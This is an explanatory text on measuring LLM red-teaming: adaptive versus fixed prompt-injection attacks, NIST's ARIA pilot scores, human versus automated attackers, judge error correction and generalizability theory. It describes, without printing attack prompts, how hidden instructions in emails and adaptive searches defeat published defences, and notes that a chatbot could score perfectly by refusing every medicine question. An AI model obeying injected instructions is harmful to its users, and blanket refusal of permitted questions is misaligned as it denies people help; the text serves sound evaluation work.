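*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same conflict on a larger scale. It tested 12 published defences, most of them originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Many of the tests involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Two of the defences, like Anthropic's 14 examples, changed only the text given to the model. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1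 per cent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

Fixed attacks can also fail to reveal differences between defences. Nasr and colleagues tested the model GPT-5 Mini without a defence and with each of seven defences. A standard fixed attack never succeeded in any of these tests, but their adaptive search succeeded 75 per cent of the time without a defence and between 47 and 81 per cent with one. The search used about 80 tasks per defence and its results vary from run to run, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 75 to 47 per cent is probably real. The defence that produced this fall made almost no difference on the other three models.

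This is a harsh test of fixed prompts because the fixed attack was a single template. A large and varied set would do better, but its prompts would still not change after a refusal.

### Three tests of the same application

In its ARIA pilot, the US standards institute NIST tested the same applications with fixed prompts, red-teaming and ordinary use. According to Amironesei and colleagues, five organisations submitted applications. The three tasks were to discuss a TV series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a user's diet and give accurate travel advice.

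*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) gives each kind of test a different purpose. Fixed prompts are for checking whether an application does what its developers claim. Red-teaming is for finding the conditions under which its safeguards fail. Tests with ordinary users are for learning how often people come across helpful or harmful information and what they intend to do with it.

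NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts gave application A its lowest score and application C its highest. The two applications' scores were close under red-teaming, but the fixed-prompt scores alone would make C look nearly nine times as risky as A.

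The choice of prompts probably explains much of this. The travel prompts were five fairly gentle questions about a trip from Gaithersburg to Baltimore. The meal planner received eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, including ones that mentioned a nut allergy and coeliac disease and one that asked for the food as raw as possible. Most of the eight gave the application a chance to break a rule, and ordinary users probably asked for such meals less often.

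NIST warns that comparisons between the applications "are not meaningful" because each one had a different task. Application C may be worse than A, meal planning may be harder than travel advice, or the meal prompts may have been harder. To find out, testers would have to give both applications the same task and prompts. The pilot was not designed for this, and according to its plan, ARIA is not a contest to find the best model.

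Comparing the three tests of a single application is safer, but even these scores do not measure quite the same thing. The score for fixed prompts comes from annotators' answers to five questions about each conversation. The other two scores include extra questions and also average in the opinions of the testers themselves. Using only the five questions common to all three tests gives these scores:

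| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel advice | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B: TV series | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Red-teaming now gives a higher score than ordinary use for all three applications, as expected when people are trying to cause failures. In the published scores, application B looked riskier in ordinary use than in red-teaming, and much of that difference came from the users' own opinions. The fixed-prompt results for A and C still point in opposite directions.

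The overall risk score for each application equals the highest of its three published test scores: 2.88 for A, 4.29 for B and 6.30 for C. Under such a rule, adding another kind of test can raise an application's overall score but never lower it, so organisations that test more thoroughly will tend to get worse scores.

The annotations were uncertain too. Four annotators made 964 risk assessments, which included a question about whether the application had violated a guardrail. An application could do this by releasing forbidden information or by withholding permitted information. NIST reports the answers before and after calibration, a term that usually means bringing annotators to a common standard:

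| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No decision, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Before calibration, the violation rate was 19 per cent of all assessments, or 29 per cent of clear answers. After calibration, it was 18 per cent. The fall from 29 to 18 per cent could mean that annotators became stricter about what counts as a violation. But the calibrated figures also cover far fewer judgements, so the mix of conversations may have changed. Either way, the rate depended heavily on decisions people made after the testing.

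### People and automated attackers

Two large studies of human and automated attackers appear to contradict each other. In one, Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with the participants in an online contest on 29 scenarios and found that people did better. Both sides faced the same model, defence and forbidden action in each scenario. The search used a language model to rewrite its most promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 69 per cent of the scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

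This comparison treats all the participants as one attacker. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had one run. If 100 people each have only a 5 per cent chance of success, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 per cent.

A crowd can therefore break everything even if most of its members are poor attackers. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search would probably also have done much better with several independent runs.

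The comparison with individuals is much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, so even these figures are rough.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found that automation did better than working by hand. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a website where people try to break AI systems. They work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible. They counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5 per cent of the cases in which they used any automation and 47.6 per cent of those they attempted by hand.

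But users chose their own methods, and those who could write a program to attack a model probably already knew more about the subject. The researchers also identified automation partly by the number of messages, initially labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after five messages was likely to count as a manual failure, so some of automation's apparent advantage may come from persistence.

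The labels were uncertain, since one of the two language models that helped assign them found 580 automated sessions and the other found 881. Only 347 cases involved automation, and in 187 of these the user had also worked by hand. Users solved 63.1 per cent of the mixed cases and 76.9 per cent of the purely automated ones. People may have combined the two methods on the challenges they found hardest, so the lower rate doesn't show that human involvement makes automation worse. Successful manual attempts were often faster.

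The two studies conflict partly because they scored different units. Mulla and colleagues scored each person separately, while Nasr and colleagues' 100 per cent figure is for a crowd as a whole. Both results are consistent with automated attacks beating many individuals but losing to a large group. Organisers can choose the unit that fits their threat model. A crowd's combined result is more relevant if thousands of strangers will have access to a chatbot, and the best individual's result is more relevant if the main concern is one determined expert.

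The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure for either purpose. In the contest, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8 per cent succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. A filter that can only block messages should not make a model easier to attack. The rate probably rose because the organisers gave prizes for the shortest successful prompt, so people who had already found one kept submitting shorter versions.

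*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) makes a smaller comparison, between attack methods devised by people and methods proposed by a language model. The same automated attacker succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, 75 per cent of the time with the human methods and 78 per cent with the language model's methods. The difference is small, and the paper gives two figures for the methods combined, 82 per cent in a table and 86 per cent in the text. This evidence is too weak to rank the two sources, but the language model's methods were clearly useful.

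These results may understate what automated attackers can do now, since the attacking models date from 2025 or earlier. In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, replacing a small attacking model with a frontier one raised success rates overall. The studies also fixed the targets in advance, so they measured whether people or machines were better at reaching a known goal. They provide little evidence about which are better at noticing a failure that nobody had thought to list.

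### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have randomly assigned human testers to open-ended or specified instructions and compared what they found. Feffer and colleagues, whose review included 38 manual exercises, come closest with simulations that varied only the instructions. They present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a substitute.

Their results suggest that there may be no general answer. Overall, success rates were lowest at the middle level of detail, but the pattern varied with the kind of harm:

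| Kind of harm | Broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| To people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions raised the success rate only for psychological harm. On the most heavily guarded open model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 per cent with broad instructions to about 5 per cent with either of the more detailed versions. This may be because developers guard heavily against some specific physical harms, so an attacker who must pursue one of them faces the strongest defences. An attacker with broad instructions can switch to an easier target, which raises the success rate but provides no information about the harm the organisers most wanted to test.

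The simulations measured how often attacks succeeded, but the main argument for open-ended testing is that it finds different failures. An experiment would need to measure that directly. The health service could run one by recruiting 128 testers and assigning them at random to four groups of 32:

| | Tester chooses the tactic | Organisers assign the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester chooses the target** | Fully open instructions | Sheet with a tactic only |
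| **Organisers assign the target** | Sheet with a target only | Sheet with both |

This design would separate two kinds of structure that most campaigns change together. Every tester would have two hours, the same hourly pay and the same frozen copy of the chatbot. The organisers would spread nurses, carers and other kinds of tester evenly across the groups, and ask people not to share tips until the end.

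Before the experiment, a separate team could plant 20 weaknesses in the test copy. The specification would cover ten of them and omit the other ten. One planted weakness might make the chatbot accept a dangerous dose of one drug only when the user writes in Welsh. The organisers would then know how many planted failures there were to find, which they never know in a real campaign. They would also count natural failures, because planted ones may be unusually easy or hard to find.

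Two pharmacists would score the transcripts in random order without seeing the instructions. They would sort the failures into types at a level of detail fixed beforehand. The main results would be the number of types found on the specification's list, the number found outside it, and how serious they were.

As in any human campaign, the sample size depends on the number of testers. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d types per tester, when the standard deviation between testers is s, each side of the comparison needs about

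n = 15.7 × s² / d².

If s is 2 and the organisers want to detect a difference of one type, they need 63 testers per side. The design has 64 testers with free targets and 64 with assigned ones, and the same split for tactics. It would take 256 hours of testing, less than a sixth of the time STAR's testers spent.

An average per tester may not show the most important result, which is how many different types of failure each side found in total. If free testers each find three failures but all find the same three, the group has found only three. The organisers should therefore count this total as well. To check whether a gap between the sides could be due to chance, they could randomly reassign the testers to the two sides thousands of times and recount each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the reassignments produced a gap as large as the real one, the instructions probably made a difference.

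A single experiment would not settle the question for every system, because the result would depend as much on the quality of the health service's specification as on the value of open-ended testing. Free testers would easily outperform a careless specification but might add little to an excellent one. Repeating the experiment with a different specification and another chatbot would help to separate the two effects.

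## Judging success and separating the model from the tester

An attack success rate depends on the model, the standards of whoever judged its replies, and the skill of whoever wrote the attacks. Differences in judging or skill can make two equally safe models look different. Organisers can measure these effects and correct for some of them, provided they plan for it before the campaign.

### Agreement beyond chance

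The simplest check on a judge is to have a second judge mark the same replies. The percentage on which they agree is easy to understand but can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose the health service's two pharmacists each mark 10 of 100 replies as unsafe and agree on 90. If each had picked 10 replies at random to mark as unsafe, they would still have agreed on about 82, because both would have marked most replies as safe (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

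Chance-corrected measures subtract this expected agreement. The best known is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the pharmacists, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The pharmacists agreed on only five of the 15 replies that at least one of them marked as unsafe, so 0.44 describes their agreement better than 90 per cent does.

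Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha is scored on a similar scale. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha also handles missing ratings and accounts for the type of rating scale. It can therefore treat a small disagreement as less serious than a complete one.

Both large human campaigns reported agreement between raters. At Anthropic, three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks and rated its success from 0 to 4, as the attacker had done. Ganguli and colleagues then recalculated agreement, counting ratings of 3 or more as successes. STAR's annotators used a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't".

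| Campaign | Raters | Scale | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The attacker and three reviewers | Five points | Fleiss's kappa | 0.32 |
| Anthropic | The attacker and three reviewers | Yes or no | Fleiss's kappa | 0.49 |
| Anthropic | Three reviewers only | Yes or no | Fleiss's kappa | 0.55 |
| STAR | Annotators | Four points | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 |
| STAR | Annotators | Yes or no | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 |

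Ganguli and colleagues call their own results "poor to fair". These can't be soundly compared with STAR's results, which look better on the full scales and worse on the yes-or-no versions. Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as a complete disagreement, so merging them removes many disagreements, which probably explains the rise from 0.32 to 0.49. If STAR's alpha already gave partial credit for close ratings, merging them would have raised it only a little.

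Agreement scores also depend on the mix of safe and unsafe replies. If the pharmacists had each marked 50 replies as unsafe and still agreed on 90 of the 100, their kappa would have been 0.80 instead of 0.44. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.818 for harm ratings of GPT-4o's replies but only 0.534 for those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. A follow-up on eight model releases, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), used both alpha and AC2, which allows for skewed ratings. AC2 was high and alpha was low for the same ratings, and most disagreements were of one step on the rating scale.

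*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the percentage of exact agreement alongside chance-corrected agreement, because chance-corrected figures can be low or unstable when nearly every reply gets the same label. Campaign reports should include both figures and the number of replies in each category.

### Disagreement despite a written rule

Anthropic left "harmful" undefined. STAR's annotators had a written rule for each conversation but still disagreed often. Weidinger and colleagues asked them to explain their ratings, and the explanations suggest several gaps in the rules. Some annotators thought a fictional story containing stereotypes "promoted" them, while others thought it only described them. Some excused a harmful reply if it came with a disclaimer. When the chatbot followed the rule at first and broke it later, some blamed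 the attacker for tricking it. Annotators also had to decide whether bull riding was a "dangerous" activity.

The health service could close gaps like these by having both pharmacists mark 50 trial transcripts and discuss every disagreement. It might then add to the rule that neither a warning nor pressure from the user excuses a dose above the limit. Transcripts marked under the old wording would need marking again, because a change in standards can shift the rate, as may have happened when NIST calibrated its annotators in the ARIA pilot.

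#### Arbitration

No rule covers every case, so STAR also had a procedure for disagreements. Two annotators rated each conversation independently. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a third rating with reasons. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings and found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments.

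This procedure deals with strong disagreements but misses some that affect the count. If one annotator chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other chooses "probably didn't", their ratings are only one step apart, so the conversation never reaches an arbitrator, even though they would disagree on a yes-or-no question. Organisers who need a yes-or-no count should send these cases to an arbitrator too. They should also calculate agreement from the first two ratings alone, since an arbitrator who has read both explanations is no longer independent.

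#### Raters from the group under attack

STAR matched raters to the subject of the attack. Medical professionals rated conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers rated those about public debate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the raters normally belonged to the group under attack, but Weidinger and colleagues also collected some ratings from people outside it. The table gives the share of conversations that each group rated as definitely or probably breaking the rule:

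| Rule | Raters in the group | Raters outside it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The paper's text gives the combined rate for outsiders as 30 per cent, but its table gives 39 per cent. The table's figure is more plausible because outsiders had a rate of 41 per cent on each rule separately, so the combined rate should be about the same. The gap between the two groups is therefore about five points, not 15, and the evidence for it comes mainly from hate speech. Only 17 per cent of the conversations had raters from both groups, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations.

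The explanations suggest that the groups noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more likely to accept a disclaimer as sufficient.

A larger panel would not fully resolve this kind of disagreement, because the right judge depends on what the campaign is meant to measure. Outsiders undercount harm as the targeted group sees it, but an expert on company policy may be the better judge of whether that policy was breached. The organisers have to choose what to measure, and they should do so before they see the results.

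### How judge error changes a score

The choice of judge affected one of the main results of Anthropic's campaign. When a model scored harmlessness, chatbots trained on human feedback appeared harder to attack as they grew larger, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Judges make two kinds of error, and we can work out their effect on a success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that the judge wrongly flags. Real failures make up a fraction of all replies equal to the true rate, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. It also flags a fraction FPR of the rest. Adding the two gives

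expected score = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two models that each fail half the time. Their judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from either model, but its errors are of different kinds. The following rates reproduce their example:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
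| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

Model B seems 14 points worse, though the two are equally safe. Collecting more replies would only make this false difference look more certain.

In practice, a judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for a harmful reply, an error they rarely made with other models. Error rates can also differ between attack methods. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a prompt, which can lead the model to reply with rambling text that a judge mistakes for compliance.

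Judge error usually inflates the score when failures are rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate that a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 overstates any true rate below 75 per cent and understates any above it. Even a much better judge can greatly overstate a low rate. Suppose 1 per cent of the health service's replies are dangerous, and its judge catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. The expected score is then 5.9 per cent, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85 per cent of the flagged replies are safe.

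Repeated attempts make false alarms even more common. If an attack counts as successful when the judge flags at least one of 100 replies, a judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe replies will report a success 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) against a model whose replies are all safe, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

### Correcting the score

If the organisers know both of the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

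true rate = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for Model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for Model B, so the false difference disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

To find the judge's error rates, people have to label some replies that the judge has also marked. Suppose the pharmacists label 100 replies as unsafe and 100 as safe, and the judge flags 90 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the safe ones. If the judge flags 18 per cent of all replies in the campaign, the corrected rate of unsafe replies is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10 per cent.

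This figure is uncertain because 200 labels give only rough estimates of the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about ±6.7 points, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of replies. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, since most replies are safe. Dividing the 200 labels between 180 safe replies and 20 unsafe ones would reduce the margin to ±5.2 points. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find the best split.

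Too few labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a case in which the false positive rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The labellers in that study could also see the judge's verdict, which may have swayed them towards agreeing with it. The health service should hide the verdicts from its labellers and give them both replies the judge flagged and replies it passed.

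#### Separate error rates for each model

Measuring the judge's errors once and using the same figures for all models avoids the expense of labelling replies from each one, but it can enlarge a false difference between models. In the example above, the average TPR is 0.83 and the average FPR is 0.23. Correcting both scores with these averages gives 38 per cent for Model A and 62 per cent for Model B, which widens the false difference from 14 points to 23.

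*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which LLM judges reversed the ranking of two models and a correction with shared error rates made the error larger. The models answered biology exam questions, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts made Gemma 3 look 12.7 points less accurate, and the correction increased this gap to 33 points. With a second judge, the correction increased the gap from 11.5 points to 21.8. The intervals around all four estimates excluded the true difference, so each estimate would have looked like a confident finding.

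Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the confident mistake but gave intervals too wide to be useful; one ran from −64 to +53 points. The intervals were this wide because both judges could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. For one judge, TPR minus FPR was only 0.09, and the correction divides by that difference. A method called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to the extent that they correlate with those labels. It did better, ranking the models correctly but overstating the gap between them, at about 14 points.

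Fiedler advises researchers to report the true positive rate minus the false positive rate for each model, with an interval, and to weaken their claims when this difference is low or varies between models. Fiedler's items were exam questions with known answers. Harmful replies are probably harder to label, so the advice applies at least as strongly to red-teaming.

### How good model judges are

Large campaigns often use a language model as the judge because people cannot read every reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four published safety judges with 6,642 human labels, using replies from four open models attacked with five methods. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

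The judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the reply. One judge correctly judged 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58 per cent of Gemma-27B's. The same kind of uneven error made Model B look worse than Model A.

These figures look worse than they would in an ordinary campaign because of how the researchers chose replies. To save money, they labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. People found 1,437 of these, or 22 per cent, to be harmful (the paper's text swaps the two percentages). The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right and consists mostly of replies that had fooled one judge. The four judges also date from 2024, and current models may do better.

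Even so, success rates count flagged replies, so the finding matters for anyone who reports them. When the researchers corrected the rates on one of the models for false alarms, the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest. This attack sends many slightly altered copies of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The correction removes false alarms but cannot add the failures that the first judge missed. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting it as a success.

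Other comparisons are less alarming. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between the judges LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while the other pairs of safety judges had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. Trends were mostly similar whichever judge the researchers used, as long as they averaged over many replies.

Model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous about some kinds of request but consistently disagreed with people. Averaging their scores did not solve the problem, so adding more models to a panel is a poor substitute for human labels.

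### Dividing up the variance

Kappa covers only the judges. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with several sources of variation at once. Researchers first choose what they want to measure, which here is the model. They then list the other conditions that affect the score, such as the tester, the item and the judge, and treat the ones they used as a sample of those they could have used. Each score is a sum:

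score = average + model + tester + item + judge + combinations of these + chance.

A combination such as "model by tester" covers cases where a tester is unusually good against one model. The researchers estimate how much each part varies, then use these variances to predict how reliable other designs would be.

Suppose a pilot study scores each attack 1 for success and 0 for failure, and gives the following variances. The figures are invented, but their total of 0.23 is about the variance that an overall success rate of 36 per cent would produce. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of each effect.

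| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.01 | 10 points |
| Tester | 0.03 | 17 points |
| Model by tester | 0.01 | 10 points |
| Residual: items, judge and chance | 0.18 | 42 points |

Reliability is the share of the variation in the models' average scores that comes from the models themselves:

reliability = model variance / (model variance + error variance).

The organisers plan to have ten testers attack each model, with 20 attacks per tester, or 200 attacks per model. If the same ten people attack every model, a skilled tester raises every model's score equally, so general skill cancels out of the comparison. Only the combination of model and tester remains, averaged over ten people, plus the residual averaged over 200 attacks:

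error = 0.01/10 + 0.18/200 = 0.0019, and reliability = 0.01/0.0119 = 0.84.

If each model has its own ten testers, one group may simply be better than another. The tester variance then counts as error too:

error = (0.03 + 0.01)/10 + 0.18/200 = 0.0049, and reliability = 0.01/0.0149 = 0.67.

Each model receives the same number of attacks. The margin of error for the difference between two models is about ±12 points when the same testers attack both models and about ±19 points when each model has separate testers. With separate testers, a true gap of 15 points could easily go unnoticed. Ignoring the testers and treating all 200 attacks as independent would give a margin of ±9 points, which is too narrow in both cases.

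Extra testers help more than extra attacks:

| Testers per model | Attacks each | Reliability, same testers | Reliability, separate testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Doubling the attacks per tester barely improves reliability, but spreading the original 200 attacks over 40 separate testers is as reliable as using ten shared ones. Separate testers are useful when sharing isn't practical, for example because the second model comes out a year later. Shared testers also learn from the first model they attack, so the organisers should vary which model testers attack first.

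Separate groups also need random assignment. If the health service sends volunteers to one chatbot and hires professionals for the other, the difference in skill biases the comparison, and recruiting more of each will not remove that bias.

Using the same testers for every model helps only with comparisons between models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes errors that change the order of scores from those that move all of them up or down. A strong group of testers raises every success rate without changing the order of the models. If the health service wants to know whether one chatbot's rate is below a threshold, all of the tester variance counts as error, and the reliability for that decision is 0.67 even with shared testers.

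#### One judge for every model

The example counts variation from the judge as part of the residual, which overstates reliability if one judge marks everything. Model A and Model B got different scores because the judge treated their replies differently, which generalizability theory calls a "model by judge" interaction. Running more attacks does not average it out. Suppose its variance is 0.005. Even with unlimited testers and attacks, reliability cannot exceed 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005) = 0.67 with one judge, or 0.80 with two.

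Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit with 350,000 judgements of general answer quality, not safety. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single judge could not reach a reliability of 0.80, however many questions the models answered. A single judge's limit was 0.798 when Anand considered six current judges and 0.600 when the panel also included three others, one of them deliberately weak.

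Better instructions greatly reduced the number of judges needed. On the same prompts, reaching 0.80 took 18 judges with a general scoring guide but three with MT-Bench's own template, which has a ten-point scale and reference answers. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit for a single judge to 0.986 but introduced a new bias, because a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first.

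A team with only one judge cannot estimate this variance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a standard reliability statistic was 0.52 for a model judge. A judge that made no errors would have produced the same value, because the statistic mostly described the replies. Running the same judge again doesn't help either, since repeated runs only measure how consistent that judge is with itself.

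Judges that are equally strict can still be unreliable if they rank the responses differently. In a study of student essays, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), AI raters varied less in strictness than human raters but were not more reliable, because they differed more in how they ranked the students. Generalizability theory also cannot detect an error that every judge shares, because it treats the average of all acceptable judges as the right answer. The human labels are therefore still necessary.

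### Estimating testers' skill

To check whether skilled or prolific testers had distorted their comparisons, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates an adjustment for each tester along with the effects of interest:

result = model type and size + tester's skill + harmfulness of the plan + recruitment site + chance.

The researchers measured each attack's success by either the tester's own rating or the lowest harmlessness score in the conversation. They measured how harmful the tester's plan was by scoring the short description the tester wrote before attacking. The main differences between model types and sizes remained after these adjustments.

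This is good evidence for that campaign, especially as Anthropic had also assigned testers to models at random. But the adjustment gives each tester a single level of skill against all models, so it would not capture a tester doing well against plain language models and badly against those trained on human feedback. Such differences make up the "model by tester" variance in the example. Ganguli and colleagues plotted each tester's estimated skill but did not report the variances, so other organisers cannot use them to decide how many testers to recruit.

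Feffer and colleagues report variances from their simulations of how instructions affect red-teaming. On the scale of their statistical model, the variance was 0.074 between target models, 0.046 between kinds of harm and 0.021 between instruction templates. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.31, compared with 1.24 for the kind of harm and 1.16 for the template. The figure for templates is probably too low because the analysis had already accounted for whether a template included examples and definitions. All the variances are rough because the analysis covered only five target models, three kinds of harm and five templates. It also covered only one AI attacker and one judge, so it gives no estimate of how much testers or judges vary.

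The closest figure for human attackers comes from conventional computer security. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) found that stable differences between people accounted for 25.5 per cent of the variance in how often they used attack techniques. In the invented example, testers' general skill accounts for 13 per cent of the total variance, but this figure measures success rather than frequency of use. An organiser could get a more relevant figure from a pilot in which a dozen testers each attack the same two or three models.

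## Turning attacks into a calibrated set of test items

Teams can turn successful attacks into fixed test items and run them on every version of a chatbot, instead of running a new human red-teaming campaign after every update. But they have to choose the items carefully, or the test will be biased against the chatbot on which the attacks first succeeded.

### From a finding to an item

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how the company moves from exploration to measurement. Subject experts first describe a threat and probe the model ad hoc. As they learn what works, they standardise their methods. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on their prompts, which the company can run automatically. Anthropic used this approach for national security risks and election integrity.

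Producing many prompts is the easy part. If the health service wants to turn the nurse's conversation about the blood thinner into items that can compare chatbots, its staff need to:

1. reproduce the failure;
2. state the rule it breaks;
3. remove duplicates;
4. write variants;
5. hold some items back;
6. try the items on many models;
7. retire items that have gone stale.

The first step is to rerun each successful attack, because some succeed only by luck. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public competition. Many failed the second time, even against the model they had originally worked on.

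A simple example shows why. Suppose testers try 100 attacks once each. Ten of them work 80 per cent of the time and the other 90 work 5 per cent of the time. About 12.5 attacks will succeed, eight of them strong and 4.5 weak. If the team reruns these, it should expect a success rate of

(8 × 0.80 + 4.5 × 0.05) / 12.5 = 53 per cent.

More than a third of the apparently successful attacks nearly always fail. If the team runs each one five more times and keeps those that succeed at least three times, it will keep 94 per cent of the strong attacks and only about 0.1 per cent of the weak ones. The extra runs cost money, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that proving an attack reliable costs far more than finding one that works once. A weak attack that leads to a fatal dose one time in 20 can still matter, so the health service could keep it as an item but run it many times in each test.

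Staff also need to decide what makes the reply a failure. After a campaign, OpenAI checks whether an existing policy covers each finding and, if so, whether the reply violates it. Ahmad and colleagues explain that if no policy applies, the company must decide whether to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. OpenAI's testers usually record the prompt, the reply, a category, a risk level and notes on how they judged the risk. If the nurse had made such notes, the staff would already have a draft of the scoring rule.

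Exact duplicates are easy to remove by computer, but near-duplicates are harder to spot. Dziemian and colleagues deleted identical attacks on the same model and scenario, but a copy that differed by a single comma would have passed this check. They later found 63 successful attacks from one participant that had almost the same wording and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. *AI Security Leaderboard* counts ten minor variations on one technique as a single working idea. The health service could likewise group similar attacks into families and report the number of families as well as the number of items.

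Variants show whether a failure extends beyond the original wording. The staff might change the drug, the patient's age or the carer's reason for asking, preferably one at a time. A pharmacist must check each variant, because a double dose may be dangerous with one drug but harmless with another. Each item could also be paired with a similar but harmless question, such as a carer asking only what the leaflet says about missed tablets. Without these harmless questions, a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing every question about medicine.

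When the staff hold items back, they should hold back whole families of variants. If they publish half the variants of the nurse's attack and keep the rest secret, a developer who fixes the published half will probably fix most of the secret half too.

### Benchmarks built from public competitions

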